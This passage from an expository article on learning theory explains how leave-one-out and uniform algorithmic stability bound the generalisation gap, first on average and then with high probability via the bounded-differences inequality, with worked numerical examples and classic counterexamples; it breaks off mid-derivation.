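# Leave-one-out stability and high-probability generalisation bounds

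## What a generalisation bound promises and why one removed example matters

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Most such theorems rely on a measure of how large or flexible the whole family of possible models is. The main alternative uses algorithmic stability, a property of the training procedure. If leaving out any one training example barely changes the resulting model's predictions, its performance on the training data should be close to its performance on new data. The idea goes back to the 1970s, but *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) only recently settled how strong its central theorem can be, up to constant factors. A short argument shows that a stable procedure has a small gap between training and new-data performance on average over many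 imagined training runs. Showing that the gap is small in nearly every run is much harder.

### The setting

The training sample is a list of n examples, S = (z₁, …, zₙ), drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. In image classification, an example is a picture with its correct label. A training procedure A turns the sample into a model, A(S). For simplicity, we assume that A is deterministic and that its output does not depend on the order of the examples. The loss ℓ(A(S), z) is a number between 0 and M that measures how badly the model does on z. The simplest case is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so M = 1.

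The population risk R(S) is the expected loss of A(S) on a new example from the same distribution. The training error is the average loss on the training sample itself:

R̂(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(A(S), zᵢ).

The generalisation gap is R(S) − R̂(S), the population risk minus the training error. We can compute the training error but not the population risk, because the distribution is unknown. Adding an upper bound on the gap to the training error gives an upper bound on the population risk.

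Some such bound is necessary because a low training error does not by itself show that a model will do well on new examples. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. With the true labels, a common network architecture fits all 50,000 training images perfectly and classifies 86 to 89% of new images correctly, depending on the training options. With random labels, training still drives the loss to zero, but the error on new images is 90%, the same as guessing. The gap can therefore be about 0.11 or 0.9 when the training error is zero.

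In practice, people hold back some data as a test set. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, agree that this gives a very good estimate of the risk, but they want a bound that needs little or no extra data because it would help to explain the statistical behaviour of the training procedure. A test set measures the gap for one finished model but doesn't show why that gap is small.

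### Why a fixed model is easy and a trained one is not

Suppose that someone had chosen a model f before seeing the sample. Its losses on z₁, …, zₙ are then independent numbers between 0 and M, each with mean R(f), and the training error is simply their average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, gives

P[R(f) − R̂(f) ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−2nε²/M²).

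Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the gap is below M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.015. If a classifier fixed in advance gets 8% of the 10,000 examples wrong, its population risk is therefore below 9.6%, unless the sample is among the at most 1% for which the bound fails. Test sets work for the same reason, because the model is fixed before it is evaluated on the test examples.

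None of this holds for A(S). The loss ℓ(A(S), z₁) depends on z₁ both as the test example and through the model, which also depends on all the other examples. The n losses are therefore no longer independent, and their expected value need not equal the population risk. For example, a procedure might store its sample in a table, return the stored label for any input it finds there, and otherwise guess among ten classes. Its training error is zero, but its population risk is 0.9 if inputs practically never repeat. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to each such table. Any one of them, fixed in advance, would get about 90% of the labels wrong on nearly every sample, but the procedure always picks the table for which its own sample is a rare exception.

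One way round this is to control every model that training could have picked. If F is the class of those models, then

R(S) − R̂(S) ≤ sup over f in F of [R(f) − R̂(f)],

and a limit on the right-hand side holds for whichever model comes out. This is uniform convergence. For a finite class it needs only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the rule that the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. (If one pipe has a 3% chance of bursting this winter and another has 4%, the chance of any burst is at most 7%, however the two are related.) With N models in the class and M = 1, the chance that any of them has a gap of ε or more is at most N·exp(−2nε²), so with probability at least 1 − δ every gap in the class is below √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). Hardt and Recht give the same argument with a slightly looser constant.

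The margin grows slowly with the number of models, N, because it depends on N only through ln N. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01 as before, going from one model to a million only doubles the margin, from 0.015 to 0.030. But the network in the CIFAR-10 experiment has 1,649,402 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, ln N is about 37 million, and with 50,000 examples the bound on the gap is about 19, although the gap cannot exceed 1.

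Counting models is a crude way to measure a class, but better measures run into similar trouble with large networks. According to Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the classic measures, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, grow with the number of parameters and often yield trivial bounds for modern language models. They then show that control over a whole class can still work with enough compression. By compressing the fine-tuning update of a billion-parameter model into very few numbers, they obtained accuracy guarantees within 6 to 11% of the accuracy they measured. The guarantee covers the compressed model, which kept 84 to 97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

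Researchers disagree somewhat about what uniform convergence can guarantee in principle. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed settings in which gradient descent reliably finds classifiers with test error at most some small ε. Even if the class contains only the classifiers that gradient descent picks, uniform convergence gives no bound smaller than about 1 − ε. Their result concerns two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training error can exceed the risk. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that the failure comes from this additional limit, which isn't needed to bound the risk from above, and that no such result is possible for one-sided bounds. They also list problems, including some in multiclass classification and linear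 regression, where learning succeeds although even one-sided uniform convergence fails.

Stability analysis does not use the class of models. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) set out to bound the probability that the gap for the model returned by training exceeds ε, whereas the usual theory bounds the probability that the worst gap in the class exceeds ε. They did so because a training procedure may never explore most of its class, and we may be unable to describe the class or assess its size.

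### Removing an example and replacing one

Write S⁻ⁱ for the sample without zᵢ. The leave-one-out predictor A(S⁻ⁱ) is the model that the same training procedure gives on the remaining n − 1 examples, trained again from the beginning. As far as zᵢ is concerned, this model might as well have been fixed in advance, because zᵢ played no part in choosing it. Each example can therefore serve as a test set of size one for the model trained without it, and the average of the results is the leave-one-out error:

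R̂ₗₒₒ(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), zᵢ).

If A(S) and A(S⁻ⁱ) have nearly the same loss on zᵢ for every i, then the training error is close to the leave-one-out error, where each model is tested on the example left out of its training set. This does not yet prove a generalisation bound, because any two of the n leave-one-out predictors share n − 2 training examples. Their losses are therefore far from independent, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them either.

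Proofs often replace an example where the idea suggests removing it, which keeps the sample at size n. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample with zᵢ swapped for a fresh draw zᵢ′. A procedure has uniform stability β under removal if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), z)| ≤ β

for every sample S of size n, every position i and every test point z. It has uniform stability γ under replacement if the same inequality holds with S⁽ⁱ⁾ in place of S⁻ⁱ and γ in place of β, whatever the new example zᵢ′ is.

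Stability under removal implies stability under replacement. Deleting zᵢ from S and deleting zᵢ′ from S⁽ⁱ⁾ leave the same n − 1 examples, so one can go from one model to the other by way of A(S⁻ⁱ). By the triangle inequality,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)| ≤ |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), z)| + |ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)| ≤ 2β.

Hence γ ≤ 2β, where γ is the smallest constant that works. β has no similar bound in terms of γ. For example, a procedure that ignores its data and returns one fixed model when n is even and a different one when n is odd has γ = 0, while β can be as large as M.

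As a simple example, suppose the examples are numbers between 0 and 1, the model is their average, and the loss is the distance between that average and the test point. Removing zᵢ moves the average by exactly 1/n times the distance from zᵢ to the average of the others, so β is at most 1/n. Replacing zᵢ also moves the average by at most 1/n. With a thousand examples, removing or replacing one changes the loss at any test point by at most 0.001.

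The word "every" makes this a very strict condition, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls it "deliberately stringent". Under the zero-one loss, removing an example either leaves a loss unchanged or changes it by 1. As Bousquet and Elisseeff note, β is therefore either 0 or 1, and it is 0 only for a procedure that always returns the same classifier. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Removing that example may change the prediction, so β = 1. But for a random new input, the chance that a particular training example is the closest one is only 1/n. The rule is therefore very stable on typical data, but β does not reflect this.

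Much of the theory began with nearest-neighbour rules. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already used the leave-one-out idea in 1974 to bound the average error of an early form of the support vector machine. In 1978 Rogers and Wagner bounded the variance of the leave-one-out error in terms of how much the model changes when one example is removed, and in 1979 Devroye and Wagner proved high-probability bounds for nearest-neighbour rules. These rules have infinite VC dimension, so theories based on it were no help, but each prediction depends on only a few nearby examples. Lugosi and Pawlak improved the bounds in 1994 using the bounded-differences inequality, and Kearns and Ron formally defined and named the underlying notion of stability in 1999. In 2002 Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability and showed that many regularised methods, which add a penalty for complicated models to the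 training error, satisfy it with β of order 1/n.

### On average, or with probability 1 − δ

A short exchange argument shows that, under uniform stability, the expected gap over all possible draws of the sample lies between −γ and γ. But the expected gap can be small even when the gap on every sample is large. A procedure whose gap is +0.3 on half of all samples and −0.3 on the other half has an expected gap of zero. Someone who trains once has only one sample, and its gap may be +0.3, so they want a statement of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the gap is at most ε". Here δ, the failure probability, is the probability of drawing a sample whose gap exceeds ε.

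A high-probability bound is even more important for people who train many times. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) gives the example of tuning, where one trains with several settings and keeps the model with the lowest training error. This selection favours runs in which the training error is misleadingly low. If the bound for each of 50 settings fails with probability at most 0.001, then by the union bound all 50 hold together with probability at least 0.95, and in that case the bound also holds for the selected model. Bounds on the average error gap for each setting don't give a similar guarantee.

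The obvious tool for turning an average into a probability is Markov's inequality. For a quantity X that is never negative, and any t > 0,

P[X ≥ t] ≤ E[X]/t.

If X has mean 0.01, it reaches 0.2 with probability at most 0.05. Markov's inequality assumes only that X is non-negative, but the generalisation gap can be negative, as Feldman and Vondrák point out. In the example with gaps of ±0.3, the mean is zero, so applying the inequality would wrongly imply that a gap of 0.3 never occurs.

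Even where Markov's inequality applies, its bound is loose when the failure probability δ is small, because the limit on X is E[X]/δ. With a mean of 0.01, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the limit from 0.2 to 10. Hoeffding's limit for a fixed model with 10,000 examples rises only from 0.012 to 0.019 over the same range, because it depends on δ only through √ln(1/δ). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen describe the same problem for excess risk, the amount by which a model's risk exceeds the best achievable, which is never negative. Markov's inequality preserves the good dependence on n but leaves a factor of 1/δ instead of the hoped-for ln(1/δ).

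### Two ways for a bound to be vacuous

A bound can be correct and still carry no information, usually because its error term is at least as large as the full range of the loss. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of a classifier whose error is guaranteed to be no more than some figure above 100%. Every model satisfies such a bound, and the limit of 19 for the CIFAR-10 network is another example.

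The other case is easier to miss because the error term may be small. Suppose a proof needs some condition to hold at each of 50,000 training examples, and the condition fails at any given example with probability at most η = 0.0001. The union bound then shows only that the probability of at least one failure is at most 5. A guarantee that holds "with probability at least 1 − 5" is vacuous, even if its error term is 0.01. Failures may still be rare. If the condition tends to fail at all the examples together, on the same few samples, the true probability of a failure could be as low as 0.0001. The union bound doesn't account for this overlap, so a proof that relies on it needs either η well below 1/n or some further fact about how the failures coincide.

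## How stability bounds the gap on average

The proof that stability keeps the expected gap small relies on a symmetry between the n training examples and one fresh example. All n + 1 are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping the names of a training example and the fresh one doesn't change any expected value.

### The exchange identity

Let zᵢ′ be a fresh example. It played no part in training A(S), so the expected population risk is the expected loss at zᵢ′:

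E[R(S)] = E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ′)].

The expected training error is the average over i of E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)]. Here the test point is also in the sample. Now exchange zᵢ and zᵢ′. The sample S becomes S⁽ⁱ⁾, the test point becomes zᵢ′, and the expected value stays the same:

E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′)].

Because A ignores the order of the examples, this value is the same for every i. Subtracting gives

E[R(S) − R̂(S)] = E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′)].

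Both losses on the right are at the same point, but only the second model had that point in its sample. The expected gap therefore equals the expected drop in loss at a point when we swap it into the sample. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) also writes the gap as the expected rise in loss at zᵢ when we swap zᵢ out. Under uniform stability, the difference in the brackets lies between −γ and γ for every S and every zᵢ′, so the expected gap does too. Since γ ≤ 2β, removal stability gives a bound of 2β.

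Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, describe an extreme case in which the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, every label is 1, and the procedure predicts 1 at the inputs in its sample and 0 everywhere else. Swapping a new point into the sample lowers the loss at that point from 1 to 0, so the expected gap is 1, and the gap is in fact 1 on every sample.

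Suppose a stable procedure takes n = 1,000 fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and returns their average as the model. The loss is the squared distance from that average to the test point. The expected gap is 1/(2n) = 0.0005, while γ is just under 2/n = 0.002. The identity is exact but γ covers the worst case, so the expected gap can be several times smaller than γ.

Rare failures of stability also have little effect on the expected gap. Suppose that the change in loss at the swapped point exceeds γ with probability at most η, and is never more than M. Kutin and Niyogi (2002) showed in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* that the expected gap is then at most γ + ηM. With γ = 0.001, η = 0.0001 and M = 1, this bound is 0.0011 for any n. η is not multiplied by n because the proof averages over the examples and doesn't require stability to hold at all of them at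 once.

### The leave-one-out error is unbiased

For the leave-one-out error we don't even need an exchange. The example zᵢ is independent of S⁻ⁱ, so the expected loss of A(S⁻ⁱ) at zᵢ is that model's expected population risk, R(S⁻ⁱ). Averaging over i gives

E[R̂ₗₒₒ(S)] = E[R(S⁻ⁱ)].

The leave-one-out error is thus an unbiased estimate of the risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. This holds for any procedure, stable or not. The memorising procedure of Rakhlin and colleagues has a leave-one-out error of 1, which is exactly its risk. Stability matters only for the step from n − 1 examples to n:

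E[R(S) − R̂ₗₒₒ(S)] = E[ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), z)] ≤ β,

where z is a new example. Statisticians relied on this method long before anyone had a theory of stability. According to *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses* (2026), Lachenbruch and Mickey deleted one observation at a time to estimate misclassification error in discriminant analysis.

### Averaged notions of stability

These proofs use only expected changes in loss, so uniform stability is a stronger assumption than they need. A procedure has hypothesis stability βₕ if, for every i,

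E|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), z)| ≤ βₕ,

where z is again a new example. This condition controls how well the leave-one-out error estimates the risk.

To control the training error, one has to look at the training points themselves. A procedure has pointwise hypothesis stability γₚ if, for every i,

E|ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ)| ≤ γₚ.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) used A(S⁻ⁱ) here instead of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾). Poggio and colleagues pointed out the mistake, and Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil corrected the definition in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (2005) so that it compares models trained on samples of equal size.

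The two can differ widely for the nearest-neighbour rule. Suppose each label is 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise, whatever the input. The rule misclassifies a new example when the example's label differs from that of the nearest training example, which happens with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The rule's hypothesis stability is at most 1/n, and its leave-one-out error is close to 0.32 on large samples. But each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero. Replacing zᵢ raises the expected loss at zᵢ from 0 to 0.32, so γₚ = 0.32 however large n is.

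Error stability is weaker than hypothesis stability. It requires only that the change in population risk, |R(S) − R(S⁻ⁱ)|, is small. The model may make different mistakes as long as it makes about as many. Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition covers every sample, whereas *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* (Kearns and Ron, 1997), which introduced the notion, allows a small probability of exceptions. Error stability controls the bias of the leave-one-out error, because that bias is the expected difference between R(S) and R(S⁻ⁱ), but it does not by itself make either estimate accurate.

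Kutin and Niyogi proved this for the training error with a learner that memorises its training examples. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the labels are 1 or −1. For a new input, the learner returns the label of the nearest training input if that is less than some tiny distance r away, and 1 otherwise. Replacing one training example can change the predictions only within r of the removed input or its replacement, a region of total length at most 4r. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the population risk therefore changes by at most 4r.

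If n = 1,000, r = 0.000001 and 30% of labels are −1, replacing an example changes the risk by at most 0.000004. The learner returns −1 on a region of length at most 2nr = 0.002, so it misses nearly all the examples with label −1. Its risk is therefore at least 0.298, while its training error is zero. If r shrinks faster than 1/n, the gap tends to 0.3 as the sample grows, even though the error stability keeps improving.

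Predictions at new inputs hardly change either, so the learner also has excellent hypothesis stability, and its leave-one-out error of about 0.3 is accurate. Predictions change much only at the point that enters or leaves the sample, and by the exchange identity that change determines the expected gap.

### From an average to a probability

The exchange identity gives the mean of the signed gap, in which positive and negative gaps can cancel. Markov's inequality does not apply directly to a signed quantity, so we need a bound on the mean of |R(S) − R̂(S)| or of its square.

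There is one important family of procedures for which the signed mean is enough. Suppose that A picks the model with the lowest training error in some class (empirical risk minimisation), and let f* be the model in the class with the lowest population risk. Then A(S) has at least the risk of f* and at most its training error, so

R(S) − R̂(S) ≥ R(f*) − R̂(f*),

where R̂(f*) is the average loss of f* on the sample. The right-hand side concerns a fixed model, so it is close to zero on most samples. The gap can therefore rarely be very negative, and little cancellation can occur. Rakhlin and colleagues conclude that for such procedures the gap tends to zero in probability exactly when its mean does.

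For other procedures, the standard route is to bound the mean square. The proof expands (R(S) − R̂(S))² into products of losses at two points. When the two points are different, renaming them turns the terms into differences between models whose samples differ in one example, and each difference contributes at most M times the stability. The products in which both points are the same training example make up only 1/n of the total, and they contribute a term of order M²/n. The argument for the leave-one-out error is similar. Bousquet and Elisseeff's version gives

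E[(R(S) − R̂ₗₒₒ(S))²] ≤ M²/(2n) + 3Mβₕ.

Chebyshev's inequality is Markov's inequality applied to a square: P[X ≥ ε] ≤ E[X²]/ε² for any ε > 0. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(S) ≤ R̂ₗₒₒ(S) + √((M² + 6Mnβₕ)/(2nδ)).

The corresponding bound for the training error has 12Mnγₚ in place of 6Mnβₕ. If the stability is of order 1/n, the error term shrinks like 1/√n, as it does for a fixed model. However, the error term has δ in its denominator, so it grows as δ gets smaller.

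The table compares the error term with the one from Hoeffding's inequality for a model fixed in advance, using M = 1, n = 10,000 and βₕ = 1/n, as for the nearest-neighbour rule.

| Failure probability δ | Hypothesis stability | Fixed model (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.084 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.019 |
| 0.000001 | 18.7 | 0.026 |

The bound is a useful 0.084 at δ = 0.05, but at δ = 10⁻⁶ it exceeds 1, the maximum loss, and is therefore vacuous. Reducing it to 0.084 at δ = 10⁻⁶ would take 50,000 times as many examples, or 500 million. If the bound had ln(1/δ) in place of 1/δ, it would take fewer than five times as many.

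The middle row applies to the earlier example of tuning with 50 settings. Making the bound hold for all 50 at once raises the error term from 0.084 to 0.59. Elisseeff and colleagues give this increase as the reason for wanting uniform stability, under which the error term grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings.

### Kearns and Ron's sanity check

Many practitioners expect the leave-one-out error to be a much better estimate than the training error. Kearns and Ron asked for something more modest, a proof that it is not much worse. They called such a result a "sanity-check bound". For any procedure that minimises the number of training errors over a class of VC dimension d, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

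|R̂ₗₒₒ(S) − R(S)| ≤ (8/δ)·√((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n).

(The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.) Their argument has three steps:

1. If A(S) gets a training example wrong, so does the model trained without it. Otherwise that second model would make fewer errors on the whole sample than A(S), which already makes the fewest possible. The leave-one-out error is therefore never below the training error. By uniform convergence the training error is close to the risk, so the leave-one-out error can hardly underestimate the risk.
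2. Uniform convergence also shows that A(S) and A(S⁻ⁱ) both have nearly the lowest risk in the class. This gives error stability, so the leave-one-out error has little bias.
3. An estimate with little bias that is almost never much too low cannot often be much too high. This is Markov's inequality again, and it brings in the factor 1/δ.

The result is reassuring mainly about how the bound depends on d and n. With d = 10, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.1, which is vacuous. For the same values, the uniform convergence bound that Kearns and Ron use for the training error is about 0.023. They wrote that they were interested in the qualitative behaviour and that both their upper and lower bounds could almost certainly be improved.

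Kearns and Ron's counterexample shows that a better proof could not eliminate the poor dependence on δ. There is only one possible input, a fair coin decides each label, and the procedure predicts the majority label in its sample, so its risk is always 1/2. If the sample has equal numbers of each label, removing any example puts its label in the minority, so every leave-one-out prediction is wrong and the leave-one-out error is 1. With 10,000 examples, such a tie has probability about 0.8%, so no valid bound for this procedure can have both a failure probability below 0.8% and an error term below 1/2. In general, a tie has probability of order 1/√n, which matches the sanity-check bound for d = 1 up to logarithmic factors.

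### Small leave-one-out error, large risk

The leave-one-out error is occasionally too high in the majority example, but it can also be far too low on about half of all samples. Kearns and Ron showed this with another learner, for inputs 0, 1, …, N − 1 (with N even), all with true label 0. Each model in the class labels half of the inputs 1, so the risk is always 1/2 and error stability is perfect. The learner chooses a model using the sum of its training inputs modulo N. The class is designed so that the model trained without xᵢ labels xᵢ according to the sum of the other inputs plus xᵢ, which is the sum of the whole sample. All n leave-one-out tests therefore have the same result. The leave-one-out error is 0 on about half of the samples and 1 on the others, so it is unbiased but always differs from the risk by 1/2.

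That learner is artificial, but the problem was known much earlier. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022), in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, credit Lunts and Brailovsky with noticing in 1967 that leave-one-out arguments give sharp bounds on the expected risk, but not necessarily bounds that hold with high probability. Lunts and Brailovsky related the variance to the procedure's stability, and gave an example in which the prediction error varies widely despite a small leave-one-out error. In 1974 Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked whether a small leave-one-out error implies a small risk with high probability for most classification methods of practical interest.

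The one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth was a natural candidate for a positive answer. It applies to two-class problems in which some unknown function in a class of VC dimension d gives every label correctly. To predict at a new input, the algorithm lists every pattern of labels that the class allows on the n training inputs and the new one. It joins two patterns by an edge if they differ at a single input, and gives each edge a direction without looking at the labels. If the training labels leave two patterns possible, these differ only at the new input, and the algorithm predicts the label given there by the pattern that their edge points to.

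When we hold out each of the n + 1 inputs in turn, the algorithm makes one mistake for each edge that points away from the true pattern. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that one can always direct the edges so that at most d of them point away from any pattern. The leave-one-out error is therefore at most d/(n + 1) on every sample of n + 1 examples. Because this error is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk after training on n examples, that expected risk is also at most d/(n + 1).

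Markov's inequality turns this into a bound of d/((n + 1)δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The best possible bound for any method is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.000001, the Markov bound is about 1,000 and the optimal bound, ignoring constants, is about 0.0024. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the algorithm always achieves the optimal bound, but Aden-Ali and colleagues refuted this. For many standard classes, including intervals on a line and half-spaces in two or more dimensions, they found ways to direct the edges that keep the optimal order of expected risk but give a risk of at least a constant times d/(nδ) with probability at least δ. This holds for δ down to order d/n, so the Markov bound is essentially tight.

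The simplest case of Aden-Ali and colleagues' construction has 2n equally likely inputs, numbered 1 to 2n, and a class of functions that label at most one input 1. The true label is always 0. They choose some training sets as "bad" and direct the edges so that, after training on a bad set, the algorithm predicts 1 at every unseen input. To keep the leave-one-out error small, they must ensure that no set of n + 1 inputs contains two bad sets. They do this with an error-correcting code, in which a set of n inputs is bad if the sum of its numbers has a particular remainder modulo 2n + 1. Two different n-input subsets of the same n + 1 inputs each contain exactly one number the other lacks, so their remainders differ and they cannot both be bad.

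There are 2n + 1 possible remainders, so choosing the most common one makes at least 1 in 2n + 1 training sets bad. With n = 1,000 distinct inputs, the leave-one-out error on any 1,001 inputs is at most 1/1,001, but at least 1 in 2,001 training sets produces a model with a risk of 1/2. The leave-one-out average includes at most one mistake from a bad training set, while the risk of the model trained on that set includes all of its mistakes.

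Further conditions on the procedure, such as being a stable compression scheme (covered in a later section), can rule out such behaviour. Another remedy is to combine many models. A conversion that Aden-Ali and others published in 2023 applies the prediction rule to the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) explains that these 3n/4 models have a small average risk with high probability. Suppose the rule ignores the order of the examples and its leave-one-out error is at most K/n at every sample size n. Then, according to *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a constant times (K + ln(1/δ))/ε examples suffice for a predictor that aggregates such models to have risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The single model trained on the whole sample may still be bad.

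These results assume that some function in the class fits every label. *Multiplicative Oracle Inequalities for Transductive Learning via Level-Set Aggregation* (Qian and Xu, 2026) drops that assumption and gives a predictor whose leave-one-out error is small on every sample. To predict the label of example i, the method takes every function in the class whose total loss on the other examples is within some tolerance of the lowest possible. It combines their predictions by majority vote, or by averaging if the loss is convex. It repeats this for a range of tolerances and returns the median of the results.

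Combining near-optimal models makes the prediction less sensitive to any one example. Removing an example changes a model's total loss by at most M, so the set of models within t of the best on the remaining examples lies between the sets for t − M and t + M on the full sample. A tolerance t is good if the larger of these two sets contains at most twice as many models as the smaller. The leave-one-out error is then at most a constant times the best model's training error plus (t + M)/n. In a finite class of N models, the number of models can double only about log₂ N times, so most tolerances in a long enough range are good. Which ones are good depends on the label to be predicted, and taking the median over tolerances avoids having to choose one.

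For classification with VC dimension d, Qian and Xu prove that the leave-one-out error is at most 16 times the lowest training error in the class plus 400·d·ln n/n. The constants are large. With d = 10, the second term is 3.7 for 10,000 examples and 0.055 for a million, and if the best model gets 5% of the sample wrong, the first term alone is 0.8. Long proved a slightly better bound for this problem in 1998, without the logarithm, but the new method has the advantage that the same construction also works for regression, density estimation and logistic regression. Other predictors avoid the factor of 16. *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses* cites a bound by Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel in which the factor is 1, for a predictor that weights models exponentially.

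Qian and Xu's inequality holds for each fixed sample and involves no probability distribution. If the examples are independent draws, the inequality implies a bound on the expected risk at a new input, because the leave-one-out estimate is unbiased. Applying Markov's inequality to this bound reintroduces the factor of 1/δ.

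## From an average guarantee to a small failure probability

Applying Markov's inequality to the square of the gap left a factor of 1/√δ in the bound. Applying it to the exponential of the gap instead leaves only √ln(1/δ), provided the exponential has a small enough mean. Under uniform stability, this condition follows from the bounded-differences inequality for functions of independent inputs, which McDiarmid published in 1989.

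### The bounded-differences inequality

Let F be a function of n independent inputs z₁, …, zₙ. Suppose that changing zᵢ while keeping the other inputs fixed never changes F by more than cᵢ, whatever the inputs are. Then, for any ε > 0,

P[F − E[F] ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−2ε²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

If F is the average of n losses between 0 and M, each cᵢ is M/n and we get Hoeffding's inequality. F can also be the result of a long procedure, such as training a model on all n inputs and then computing its generalisation gap.

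If every cᵢ equals c, changing all the inputs at once could move F by as much as nc. The theorem shows that F exceeds its mean by c√(n ln(1/δ)/2) or more with probability at most δ. When n is large, this distance is far smaller than nc. With n = 10,000, c = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, F could move by as much as 1, but it exceeds its mean by about 0.012 or more on at most 5% of samples.

The proof reveals the inputs one at a time. After each one, we forecast F by its expected value given the inputs seen so far. Call the forecast after k inputs Yₖ. The first forecast, Y₀, is the mean E[F], and the last, Yₙ, is F itself, so F − E[F] is the sum of the n steps Dₖ = Yₖ − Yₖ₋₁. If F is the average of 1,000 fair coin flips, for instance, each flip moves the forecast up or down by 0.0005. Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, gives the argument in full:

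1. Given the first k − 1 inputs, the step Dₖ has mean zero, because the old forecast already averages over everything that zₖ might be. A sequence of forecasts with this property is a martingale.
2. Given the first k − 1 inputs, Dₖ lies in an interval of length cₖ. To see this, compare two possible values of zₖ. For any fixed values of the later inputs, F differs by at most cₖ between the two cases. Since the inputs are independent, the later ones have the same distribution in both cases, so the two forecasts also differ by at most cₖ.
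3. If a quantity D has mean zero and lies in an interval of length c, then E[exp(θD)] ≤ exp(θ²c²/8) for every number θ. This is Hoeffding's lemma. The exponential function is convex, so the worst case is a D that takes only the two end values of the interval, and some calculus settles that case.
4. Applying the lemma to the last step, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first gives E[exp(θ(F − E[F]))] ≤ exp(θ²C/8), where C = c₁² + … + cₙ².
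5. Markov's inequality, applied to this exponential with θ > 0, shows that F − E[F] reaches ε with probability at most exp(θ²C/8 − θε). The best choice, θ = 4ε/C, gives exp(−2ε²/C).

The constant depends on the length of the interval in step 2. If we knew only that Dₖ is at most cₖ in absolute value, the interval could be 2cₖ long, and the limit on F − E[F] would be twice as large.

### The bound for uniformly stable training

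We now take F to be the generalisation gap, R(S) − R̂(S), and replace zᵢ by zᵢ′. The loss at each new example changes by at most γ, so the population risk, which is the average of these losses, also changes by at most γ. In the training error, the losses on the n − 1 unchanged examples change by at most γ each. The remaining loss changes from ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) to ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′). Stability does not bound this change, because the example changes along with the model, but both losses lie between 0 and M and have weight 1/n, so the change contributes at most M/n. The gap therefore changes by at most 2γ + M/n.

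With this value for every cᵢ, the sum of squares is (2nγ + M)²/n. The exchange identity limits the expected gap to γ. Setting the failure probability equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(S) − R̂(S) ≤ γ + (2nγ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Bousquet and Elisseeff stated the theorem in terms of removal. Since γ ≤ 2β, it becomes

R(S) − R̂(S) ≤ 2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

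If β = 0, the model doesn't depend on the data, and the bound is the same as for a model fixed in advance. Otherwise the model depends on its sample, which adds 2β to the bound for the mean and 4nβ√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for the fluctuations around it.

A similar proof works for the leave-one-out error. It gives

R(S) − R̂ₗₒₒ(S) ≤ β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

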